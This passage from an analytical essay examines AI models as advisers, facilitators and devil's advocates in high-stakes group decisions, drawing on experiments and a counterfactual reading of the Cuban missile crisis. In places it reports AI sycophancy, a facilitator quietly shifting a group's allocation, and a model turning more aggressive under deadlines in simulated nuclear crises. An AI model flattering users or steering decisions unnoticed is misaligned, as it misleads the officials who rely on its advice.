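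Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did. Results differed little whether one member had the final say or all decided together, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. Carly Wayne, one of the four researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". The participants were not ministers with their own departments and expertise, so real cabinets may differ. But a leader shouldn't assume that having several colleagues in the discussion will offset an AI's hawkish advice.

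### Experiments with an AI in the group

Researchers have tested AI in live group discussions since 2024, mostly as a facilitator that manages the conversation without knowing the answer.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had groups of five choose a city for a sporting event in ten minutes of online chat. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, the best city's total was 6 and the runner-up's was 2. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on those the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds to encourage people to contribute and to keep track of pros and cons.

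In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when the group agreed too quickly. It wrote either to the whole group or to each member privately. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide real money among charities, a question with no correct answer.

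| Study | Did people speak less? | Did they agree more? | Did they share more? | Did they decide better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsobay and colleagues | No clear change | Most groups were unanimous in every condition | Yes, 2.9 more facts out of 30 | No clear change (23% right with AI, 31% without help) |
| Córdova and colleagues | No clear change | Yes, 57 to 59% more messages of agreement | Yes with a shared AI (2.3 private facts about the best candidate, up from 1.7); unclear with private ones | Yes (56.5% right with AI, 32.6% without) |
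| Parisi and colleagues, second study | Slightly (14.0 turns, down from 15.0) | No clear change | Not measured | No correct answer |

None of these experiments shows that groups reach agreement sooner when an AI takes part, because each either had a fixed discussion length or measured only how much people agreed.

The first two studies reached different conclusions about whether AI improves decisions, probably because of how the researchers divided the facts among group members. In the hiring task, members started out favouring different candidates, so they had a reason to compare what they knew. In the city task, everyone started out favouring the same wrong city. If the AI-assisted groups had simply added up the facts they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city, but only 23 per cent did. At least half of the groups that chose wrongly had therefore mentioned enough facts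 to choose correctly. A cabinet that shares a false assumption about an enemy is more like the groups in the city task.

The hiring result also depends partly on agreement, because a group counted as right only if all three members chose the best candidate. Some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member who disagreed. That helps when the majority is right, but Janis would have worried about a war cabinet whose AI produced more messages of agreement.

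Parisi and colleagues found that AI can also influence a group's decision without changing how much its members agree. One version of the facilitator lowered the share going to a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points. The transcripts suggest that the AI made members' unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. The summarising version wrote 59 per cent of the words in its discussions. Participants said it made them feel included, although they did not share turns more equally. A minister's sense of being heard is therefore poor evidence that the AI ran a fair meeting.

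An AI that joins the discussion as a member may have different effects. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents repeatedly describe an abstract shape to random partners. Compared with groups of people only, agreement was 8.0 per cent stronger when one member in eight was an AI, but 23.1 per cent weaker when one in three was. At three in four, agreement recovered, but the group settled on the AI's style of description, such as a list of triangles where people had described a rabbit. Describing shapes differs greatly from deciding on war, but a cabinet could reach a high share of AI voices without noticing if several ministers read out answers from their own chatbots. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that even a single AI teammate changed the words people used and what they paid attention to.

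### First, last or only when asked

A chair could let the AI speak first, last, or only when asked. No published experiment with human participants seems to have compared all three.

If the AI speaks first, the other participants may anchor on its view. Its points also become information that everyone shares, which groups tend to discuss at the expense of what only some members know. In debates between models, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that the strongest model's influence on the majority was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last. The final answers were also more accurate when it went first. This would support letting an AI open the meeting if it were the best-informed participant, but nobody has shown that it is on questions about how an enemy will react.

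An AI that speaks last can't anchor the opening views, and it can point out facts that nobody has mentioned. But sycophancy may lead it to repeat the majority view. A fluent closing summary could then make a divided cabinet look unanimous, with no time left to object. Late speakers can also be influential. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), where models planned group trips, later proposals were accepted more often when the participants wanted different things, perhaps because later speakers could adapt to earlier feedback.

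If the AI waits to be asked, people should have time to commit to their own views before they hear its view. But important facts could go unmentioned, because ministers won't ask about an obstacle they have never heard of, such as a swamp. A president can question the AI at any time, but a junior adviser may hesitate to do so for fear of becoming a nuisance.

Letting the AI decide when to interrupt is not yet a good alternative. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), participants endorsed 34.5 per cent of the moments models chose to contribute to a group chat, compared with 76.1 per cent of the moments people chose in hindsight.

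A cabinet could combine the safer parts of these arrangements. Ministers would give their views first, and the leader would speak last. The AI would then list important claims that appear in only one paper and that nobody has raised, without recommending a course of action. After that, the chair would reopen the discussion and let anyone question the AI. In April 1961 such a list could have included the swamp and the objections in Schlesinger's memos, but it would have missed Rusk's military judgement, which he had kept to himself.

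## The Cuban missile crisis ExComm compared with AI counsel

Eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs, many of the same advisers helped Kennedy through the far more dangerous Cuban missile crisis. Janis later cited them as a group that avoided groupthink. The crisis is a good case for comparing human advice with AI advice because Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts 43 hours of tape and considers the crisis the best-documented case of a president making decisions in such danger.

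### Thirteen days in October

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites for medium-range nuclear missiles in western Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October. Kennedy called together about a dozen senior advisers, a group he later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm.

At first Kennedy and the group leaned towards an air strike. Over the next few days, opinion moved towards a naval blockade. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, gives the main reasons: a strike would miss some of the missiles, kill many Russians and leave no room for diplomacy. On 21 October the general in charge of tactical aircraft confirmed to Kennedy that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 per cent of the missiles. Kennedy announced the blockade the next day, calling it a quarantine.

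Kennedy missed several early meetings because he kept to his campaign schedule so that journalists would not notice the crisis. His brother Robert later wrote that the advisers spoke more freely without the president. But according to Morgan, the sociologist David Gibson studied how the members talked and found that the debate still adjusted to the president's leanings. To agree on the blockade, the members also had to stop discussing some of its risks, such as the risk that if it failed, they might have to bomb missiles that had become ready to fire in the meantime.

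On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev sent a private letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Nearly everyone in ExComm wanted to answer only the first letter. Kennedy thought they had to deal with the public offer, and he considered the Jupiters obsolete. If Americans learned that he had invaded Cuba when he could have traded the missiles away, he told the group, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war." JFK Library's *Black Saturday* (2022) includes the recording.

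Around midday a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The news reached the White House that afternoon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended attacking Cuba by Monday morning, but Kennedy did not order an attack. That evening he sent Khrushchev a letter in which he promised not to invade and did not mention Turkey. He told only a few advisers that Robert Kennedy would also give the Soviet ambassador a secret promise to remove the Jupiters within four or five months. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October.

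### The legend and the tapes

For decades, the best-known account of these meetings was *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put the memoir together. In it, Robert Kennedy leads a thoughtful debate that turns the group away from a surprise attack.

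The tapes contradict much of Robert Kennedy's memoir. The historian Sheldon Stern compared the two in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* and found that Robert Kennedy was a consistent hardliner who preferred air strikes to a blockade. Robert Kennedy claimed that ExComm spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on any other question, but Stern writes in History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis* that it was not even one of the main themes. Dobbs hears less consistency in the same tapes. Robert Kennedy argued for an invasion on the first day and wondered aloud about staging an incident as a pretext, but later he moved between the camps depending on the signals from his brother and from Moscow.

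The legend also includes the "Trollope ploy", named after a fictional woman who treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. Robert Kennedy supposedly suggested accepting the friendlier first letter and ignoring the second. Thompson and Thompson list several other advisers who have been credited with the idea. Stern argues in History News Network that the administration invented the story to hide the promise about Turkey. His *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*, also published there, describes how President Kennedy misled even former president Dwight Eisenhower. When Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets had set any other conditions, Kennedy told him the only one was the promise not to invade. Dobbs thinks the story is partly true, since the public reply did concentrate on the first letter.

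Recent historians give less credit to skill. Morgan describes the outcome as a dangerous draw that both sides reached through miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck. Serhii Plokhy's history stresses poor judgement, poor intelligence and cultural misunderstanding, according to a review on Bunk. The tapes also miss most of the Kennedy brothers' most confidential conversations, and the president knew when the recorder was running.

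### What Washington did not know

Kennedy's advisers argued from a badly mistaken picture of the island and the sea around it. Most of the table comes from Dobbs.

| Subject | What ExComm believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel in Cuba | 6,000 to 8,000 technicians | About 43,000 troops |
| Short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba | None known | 98 (Dobbs) or 104 (Morgan) |
| Soviet missile ships on 24 October | About to meet the US Navy | More than 500 miles away, after turning back the day before |
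| The freighter *Grozny* | Probably carrying missile fuel | Carrying ammonia for a nickel plant |
| A US Navy plane on 27 October | Hit by a Cuban shell | Undamaged |
| Soviet submarines near Cuba | No nuclear weapons known | Four submarines with nuclear torpedoes |

The short-range warheads mattered most because Soviet troops could have used them against an American landing or the naval base at Guantanamo, and American officials did not learn of them until 1992.

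The submarine B-59 was one of the four. On 27 October American ships dropped small explosive charges to make it surface, and its captain began to think war might have broken out. According to the JFK Library, when it surfaced, American planes dropped flares to light their photographs. The crew thought they were under attack and prepared to dive and fire the nuclear torpedo, until someone on an American ship apologised. RSIS (2025), a think tank in Singapore, cites Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, as an example of human intuition averting a catastrophe. Participants' accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing, but nobody in the White House knew about any of it.

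An AI adviser could have corrected few of these errors, because nobody in Washington had a document describing the warheads or the torpedoes. But software that compared ExComm briefings with the CIA's reports might well have caught the mistake about the *Grozny*. CIA officials had correctly identified the ship's cargo before Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told ExComm that it was probably missile fuel.

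### Two predictions about AI

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* that AI could usefully support leaders in a crisis like this one. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they think it could offer an unemotional perspective, analyse more data and help leaders consider several possible motives for an opponent's actions. They want people to keep control, partly because AI can't feel fear or trust. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that groups of specialised models could also help by mapping the ways a crisis might escalate or end.

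Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes nearly the opposite prediction. In 1962 most officials believed the United States should keep hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere, and they could not be sure whether the missiles had warheads. An AI system trained on the doctrine of the day might therefore have treated destroying the missiles before they were ready as the cautious option. In this account, Kennedy knew better because he had seen combat and had watched his government fail at the Bay of Pigs.

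The Brookings argument concerns a machine with the power to order an attack, which an adviser lacks. Its contrast between Kennedy and everyone else is also exaggerated, since Kennedy himself leaned towards an air strike at first. The argument includes the concession that very good AI might have recommended restraint.

No experiment can show which prediction about 1962 is right, so the comparisons that follow rest on reasoning rather than evidence. They assume a capable present-day model that knows nothing of later events and has only the documents available in Washington at the time.

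### The September estimate

On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies approved a formal estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba*. They judged that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba mainly to protect Castro's government, and that placing medium-range missiles there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". The first such missiles had reached a Cuban port ten days earlier. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind in American intelligence history.

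In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent defended the September 1962 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. Kent, who had led the board that produced the estimate, wrote that the agencies had no direct evidence of missiles at the time and relied instead on how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises. A language model would probably have made the same mistake, because it would have had the same precedents and no reports that contradicted them.

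An AI adviser could have pointed out that the agencies were hardly looking. On 10 September a group under Bundy had suspended U-2 flights over the middle of Cuba for fear of losing a plane, and the pause lasted five weeks. The lack of photographs was therefore weak evidence that no missiles were there. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962* quotes a cable that John McCone, the director of the CIA, sent on 16 September from his honeymoon in France, urging his deputy to study whether the Soviets might secretly bring in missiles. The estimate's conclusions do not mention this possibility. A model with McCone's cable and the flight schedule could have connected his concern to the gap in photographs.

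Rereading old reports might have helped more in the following weeks. A CIA informant watched a Soviet ship unload at the port of Mariel on the night of 19 September and reported rockets more than 20 metres long. Analysts in Washington thought he had probably seen anti-aircraft missiles, partly because the new estimate made anything else seem unlikely. An AI model could have detected at once that those missiles were only about half as long as the rockets he described.

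But that report was one of more than a thousand from observers in Cuba over six months. Kent thought only two or three should have alarmed anyone, and that the collection contained something to support almost any theory. Suppose a model had recognised all three and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others (an invented rate). Analysts would have received about 20 false alarms and three real ones, at a time when aerial photographs kept proving observers wrong. Kent also warned against always reporting the worst case, because readers either stop listening or panic.

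In 1964 Kent joked that the alternatives to his method were the medicine man and "the 'programmer' and his computer". His article describes many ways a mind can go wrong, yet his board still misjudged Khrushchev. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) concludes from this that awareness of mental traps is not enough. Telling a model in its system prompt to avoid bias would probably not be enough either.

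### The first meeting

By 16 October Kennedy and his advisers knew about the missiles in Cuba and were deciding how to get rid of them. A model could have helped by connecting files that different departments kept. That evening Kennedy compared the Soviet move to the United States suddenly putting missiles in Turkey, and Bundy reminded him that it had done so. Given the NATO papers, a model could have raised the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and the possibility of trading them, before the first meeting. But it might never have received those papers if a staff member had searched only for documents about Cuba.

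The model would also have repeated the errors in its documents. These estimated that there were only a few thousand Soviet personnel in Cuba and listed no short-range nuclear warheads, so the model would have forecast far too few casualties from an invasion. Kennedy and others initially suspected that Khrushchev wanted to trade the missiles for concessions over Berlin, a theory few historians now accept. After processing a year of cables about Berlin, the model would probably have ranked that motive near the top.

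The Brookings argument is most convincing about this first day. Kennedy had warned publicly in September that he would act if Cuba gained the means to attack the United States, and most of the people asking the questions wanted an air strike. A model that tends to agree with its users could have given them a fluent plan for one. It would very likely have mentioned a blockade too, as McNamara did that evening.

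Speed seems a greater danger here than doctrine. The advisers changed their minds over several days, as they learned how many missiles a strike would miss and considered what Khrushchev would do next. If a model had produced a polished strike plan by lunchtime, Kennedy might have seen less reason to keep them talking. A model could have been more useful later in the week, by tracking the risks that Gibson says the group stopped discussing and raising them again before the final choice.

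### The loss of the U-2

Before Anderson's death, Kennedy had said that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American planes would attack the missile battery responsible. A model given the papers of 27 October would have had that decision and the Chiefs' advice to attack by Monday, and it could easily have recommended carrying out the plan. It would also have treated the false report about the Navy plane as true, which made the shooting look like part of a coordinated campaign. The Chiefs had also just set a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under deadlines in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

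Nobody in ExComm could explain why Moscow would shoot down an American U-2 while offering a deal. A model could have suggested the correct explanation, that Moscow had not ordered it. Khrushchev had forbidden his troops to fire on the U-2s, but an absent general's deputy in Cuba gave permission. The day's papers contained a parallel case, in which another American U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Far East that same day by mistake and without Kennedy's knowledge. That incident suggested that a Soviet officer could also have acted without orders during the crisis.

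Sorensen recalled 40 years later that Kennedy wanted to find out who had authorised the shot before he retaliated. An AI adviser would therefore mostly have given a cautious president more reasons to be cautious. The same model might have given a president who wanted to hit back a different list of explanations, with deliberate Soviet escalation at the top.

Holmes and Wheeler's case for an unemotional adviser looks strong here, because a pilot had just died and tired men were discussing bombing. But fear also helped to end the crisis. Castro expected an invasion and wrote to Khrushchev that the Soviet Union should respond to it with a full nuclear strike. According to Morgan, this letter and the loss of the U-2 made Khrushchev more determined to settle. If he had been calmer, he might have held out for better terms.

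### The reply to the second letter

Bundy told Kennedy that the advisers had informally agreed that Khrushchev had written the first of the two letters and that "his own hard-nosed people" had then overruled him. In fact, Khrushchev wrote both. After sending the first, he read a translation of a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann that proposed trading the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba. Plokhy adds that Khrushchev woke to find that no invasion had taken place and decided to demand more.

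Lippmann had published the column on 25 October, so any model that could search newspapers would have found it. The model could have shown ExComm the column next to the second letter and proposed a simpler explanation than a coup in the Kremlin. This is probably the best example from the crisis of what AI could have added, because the column was public and relevant, and the advisers badly misread the letter without it.

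A model that summarised the government's own papers would more likely have supported the consensus against the trade. The ambassador in Turkey reported that the Turks would oppose it, and Bundy warned that it would damage the alliance. Most of the written advice opposed Kennedy's position, so a summary that weighted each side by its number of experts would have opposed it too. If Kennedy had explained to the model why he favoured the trade, it might have agreed with him, but it might have agreed just as readily with Bundy if he had argued the opposite.

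AI could have saved time. ExComm took about ten hours to produce its reply, in what Dobbs calls "government by exhaustion". A model could have drafted five versions in a minute and checked each for promises that contradicted an earlier message.

An AI adviser could not have helped much with Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm did not know about the promise, so a model that those members consulted on the night of October 27 would have analyzed the offer without its most important part. Kennedy could have told the model, but that would have created a record of a deal he was ready to cancel if it leaked.

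### Why the crisis is a poor test of a model

Testing a current model on the documents of October 1962 would show little about the quality of its advice, because it has learned from its training text how the crisis ended. If it recommends a blockade and a secret trade involving the Jupiter missiles, it may only be repeating the history books. Telling it to forget everything after 16 October doesn't remove what it learned. Changing the names helps a little, but a model could still recognise the crisis from an island, a hidden missile base and two contradictory letters.

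The choice of documents also reveals part of the answer. Historians have spent 60 years picking out the reports that turned out to matter, so a test file would probably include the Mariel informant and leave out hundreds of observers who were wrong. A fair test would need all the records, including the mistaken reports, but Dobbs estimated in 2008 that the public could see less than half of the American records on the crisis.

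Some of what the model learned is also false. Writers repeated the story of the Trollope ploy for decades, so a model could recommend the ploy as a proven way to handle contradictory offers. People have made this kind of mistake too. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as defence secretary, wrote that the planners of the Vietnam War believed controlled escalation would work on Hanoi because it had worked on Khrushchev.

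No one knows the correct answer, either. The blockade ended well, but it led American ships to harass a submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. An air strike might have led to nuclear war, or, as Dobbs concedes, Khrushchev might have accepted the humiliation. A test that gives a model full marks for choosing the blockade would reward it for matching one choice that had a lucky outcome.

Nuclear false alarms pose a similar problem. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that would look for reasons to doubt a warning of nuclear attack. The aim is sensible, but no country has ever received a true warning of a nuclear missile attack, so an algorithm could get every historical case right by always labelling the warning false.

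A model trained only on text from before October 1962 would have no information about how the crisis ended. It would also have far less training data, so it would probably be much weaker than the models leaders use now, and its failures would be little guide to theirs. Invented crises also avoid the problem of a known ending, and they can generate a large record to study. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports that the models in Payne's games produced 760,000 words of reasoning, about three times the length of ExComm's recorded deliberations. But an invented crisis has no real adversary like Khrushchev whose response could show whether the advice was good.

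Testing models on crises that are still going on would be fairer. Officials could record a model's answers next to those of their own advisers, seal both, and compare them once the other side's decisions become known, which took 30 years for some of the decisions of October 1962.

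## AI as devil's advocate and as a source of rival cases

An AI adviser can criticise a plan as easily as it can recommend one. Leaders have long had two ways of getting such criticism from people. One is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. The other is multiple advocacy, in which advisers who actually disagree and have comparable resources each argue for their own option before the leader.

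Suppose a cabinet favours sending warships to escort merchant ships through a blockade. A devil's advocate might point out that nobody has planned for a mine sinking the first escort. The cabinet could then fix the plan, or drop it without an alternative. Under multiple advocacy, the foreign minister would argue for neutral inspections while the admiral argued for escorts, and each would have to defend a plan that could fail.

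### What multiple advocacy requires

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) studied American decisions on commitment, intervention and escalation, and identified nine ways advice to a president breaks down. Sometimes nobody speaks for an unpopular option, or the advisers settle their differences privately and give the president a unanimous recommendation. At other times, as before the Bay of Pigs, only the people promoting a plan have checked its assumptions.

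George wanted the advocates to have comparable information, expertise, analysts, standing with the president and skill at bargaining. They also needed enough time to answer one another. Someone close to the president had to supervise the debate, and George gave this job to the national security adviser. This neutral "custodian" would find an advocate for a neglected option or help a department that lacked analysts. The custodian should not advise on policy, defend it in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions. By that standard Marco Rubio is badly placed to be a custodian, because a secretary of state does at least three of these things.

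In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens examines multiple advocacy using Jimmy Carter's presidency. It is a hard case because Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, managed the process while openly arguing against the secretary of state.

The political scientist I. M. Destler doubted that a neutral custodian would have enough power. George had pointed to Robert Cutler, who held the post under Eisenhower, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than the role needed. He also thought it was hard to predict whether such an official could survive in a real bureaucracy. The objection is serious because an adviser strong enough to make the Pentagon share its analysis will probably have opinions that the president wants to hear, while a neutral one may be easy to ignore.

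A review thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), concluded that the practices George recommended had helped governments find avoidable errors. But governments had applied them so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate the system as a whole.

Language models could help most by narrowing the gap in resources between ministries. A foreign ministry with three analysts on a region could use one to estimate the cost of an inspection plan overnight, while the defence ministry's much larger staff worked on naval escorts. But the model would not improve the foreign minister's standing with the leader, and the defence ministry could use one too. If the same model drafted both ministries' cases, they might contain the same mistake.

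### George Ball and Vietnam

George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, was the best-known opponent of the Vietnam War inside Lyndon Johnson's government. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memo questioning the assumptions behind American policy and sent it to Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy. Johnson did not read it until an aide gave it to him the following February. On 21 July 1965 Ball told Johnson and his senior advisers that the United States could not win. Johnson questioned him closely and heard more from him that afternoon. A week later Johnson announced that he was raising the number of American troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

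James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the White House, wrote in 1968 that officials had "warmly institutionalized" Ball as their devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, which let him feel that he had done his duty and the others feel that they had given the case against the war a fair hearing.

But Ball meant his objections. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson called him a devil's advocate so that anyone who heard of his opposition would not think the government was divided. The label also gave his colleagues a reason to dismiss his warnings as part of the routine.

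Johnson may have largely made up his mind before the July meeting. Four days earlier, McNamara's deputy had cabled that the president currently intended to approve the troops. Johnson's questions to Ball still seem serious, and Ball could not offer a way to withdraw without heavy political damage. The meeting may have been a real test of the plan, or mainly a way to show that Johnson had listened.

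### Israel's review unit

After the war of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a small, permanent review department whose officers criticise other analysts' assessments and write papers arguing for different conclusions. Before the war, the service had believed that Egypt would not attack until it had acquired better long-range weapons, and had explained away the signs that it was about to. The department is often known by an Aramaic phrase that means roughly "the opposite is likely". Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, has written that its officers are experienced and respected, and that their memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and to the main decision-makers.

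This arrangement solves some of Ball's problems, because the officers don't need an aide to get a paper to the top and disagreeing is their job. But it did not prevent Israel from being surprised when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. According to Israeli press reports, in the weeks before the attack the unit had challenged the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred, but senior officers did not change their assessment.

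A leader learns little from the mere fact that a permanent critic objects. Suppose 30 per cent of plans are bad, and an ordinary adviser objects to 80 per cent of the bad plans and 20 per cent of the good ones (the figures are made up). When this adviser objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 30 to 63 per cent. If the adviser objects to every plan, the chance stays at 30 per cent. The leader then has to read the objections to learn anything, and a busy leader may reasonably stop listening. An AI told to attack every plan has the same drawback.

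### Experiments with human dissent

Most experiments have compared formal methods of disagreement with ordinary discussion. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students solve a company's strategic problem. Some groups used devil's advocacy. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which two subgroups argue for opposing plans, and the rest sought consensus. Both formal methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again.

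Part of the benefit seems to come from making better use of the group's members. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member.

It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Schweiger's team found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish their plans. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the available experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on one expert's report, but the comparisons involving dialectical inquiry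 were inconclusive.

Real disagreement seems to work better than either role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this with a case about how much compensation to award. According to *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low sum. A third person sometimes argued for a high one, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted identical arguments for both. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for their original view, while a real dissenter made them think more widely.

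Nemeth's team then tested a devil's advocate who the group knew believed the assigned position. People who faced an authentic dissenter still produced more and better solutions. This devil's advocate's situation resembled Ball's, and the result suggests that Johnson's label could have weakened Ball's arguments even among colleagues who knew he was sincere.

Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says a real challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong.

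*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. Including a member who preferred another option reduced this tendency more than assigning a devil's advocate did. A leader who can do either should therefore invite a minister who opposes the plan rather than ask a supporter to criticise it.

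### Experiments with AI dissent

Everyone knows that an AI critic is following an instruction, so the results for role-play may be the better guide. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI critic with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate prediction model. The researchers had left Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences out of that model's training data, so its advice on them was especially poor.

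GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four versions. It criticised either the prediction model's advice or the group's majority view, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that criticised the model's advice throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate, by about 0.14 of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence, because the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047) and the experiment tested four versions. The devil's advocate did not reliably stop groups from following wrong advice or help them with the defendants on whom the advice was worst.

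An AI critic that attacked the majority's view had no significant effect. The interactive version was tested with only 17 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may argue better. Some participants found the critic repetitive and ignored it. The groups that became more accurate also rated their own performance lowest, so a cabinet might drop a useful critic because its meetings felt worse.

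An AI critic can also make it easier for a junior member to disagree. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" with a different opinion. When an AI posted its own counterarguments every eight messages, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. In another version, juniors could also privately send the AI objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, perhaps because they disliked watching the seniors dismiss their ideas as coming from a machine.

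A junior participant quoted in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less alone because someone else had also disagreed. Another thought the AI wasn't worth the effort if the decision stayed the same.

In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the AI posted devil's advocate messages as well as giving other help, so the results don't show the effect of those messages alone. Groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously, which is surprising because a devil's advocate is meant to encourage disagreement.

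### Two models arguing before a human judge

AI can also argue both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. The share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent when a single model argued for one claim and answered questions.

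The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the two sets of judges started from different levels. They finished about nine points apart, and the percentages correspond to roughly 92 and 80 judges, so the gap could be chance. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence. But the judges chose between only two claims, one of which was always true, whereas a leader may have to choose between two plans that are both bad.

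Carro's team also found that accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when they counted several judges' separate votes and gave confident judges more weight. In a separate test, people discussed the debate afterwards, but this added nothing. Ministers who read two rival cases should therefore write down their views before they talk.

Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. In panels of copies of one model, a judge who disagreed with all the others gave up a correct view more often than a wrong one. In panels of different models, such a judge gave up a wrong view more often. A leader who has no time to read the two cases should ask an official, rather than another chatbot, to judge them.

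In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator, which is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate. It read British participants' opinions on divisive political questions, wrote statements that a small group might accept and revised them after the members criticised them. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers found that the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. Such a tool could help a cabinet draft an agreed text after a decision, but using it beforehand could make ministers comfortable with a plan without checking whether the plan would work.

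### Can a machine replace a dissenter?

An AI critic's biggest practical advantage over a human adviser is that it has no career to protect. It can also criticise a plan at any hour, and again each time the plan changes.

An AI devil's advocate has limited independence. The same officials who want an attack may write its instructions, and a sycophantic model may soften its criticism when the user disagrees. It also lacks information that officials know but have not written down, for example that an ally's finance minister privately opposes sanctions. Officials can also easily switch it off, whereas George Ball kept raising his objections to escalation in Vietnam until he left the government in 1966.

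In Nemeth's experiments, arguments had less effect when they came from someone playing a role than when the same words came from someone who believed them. An AI told to oppose a plan is plainly playing a role. Staff could instead ask for several assessments of the plan without assigning a side. If most of them opposed it, that might carry more weight than criticism the staff had requested, but nobody seems to have tested this with officials.

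The worst use would be to ask an AI for objections after the leader has decided. A human dissenter used in this way can complain and may resign. With an AI, staff could generate the criticism, attach it to the file and later cite it as proof of a debate.

### A procedure for the counter-case

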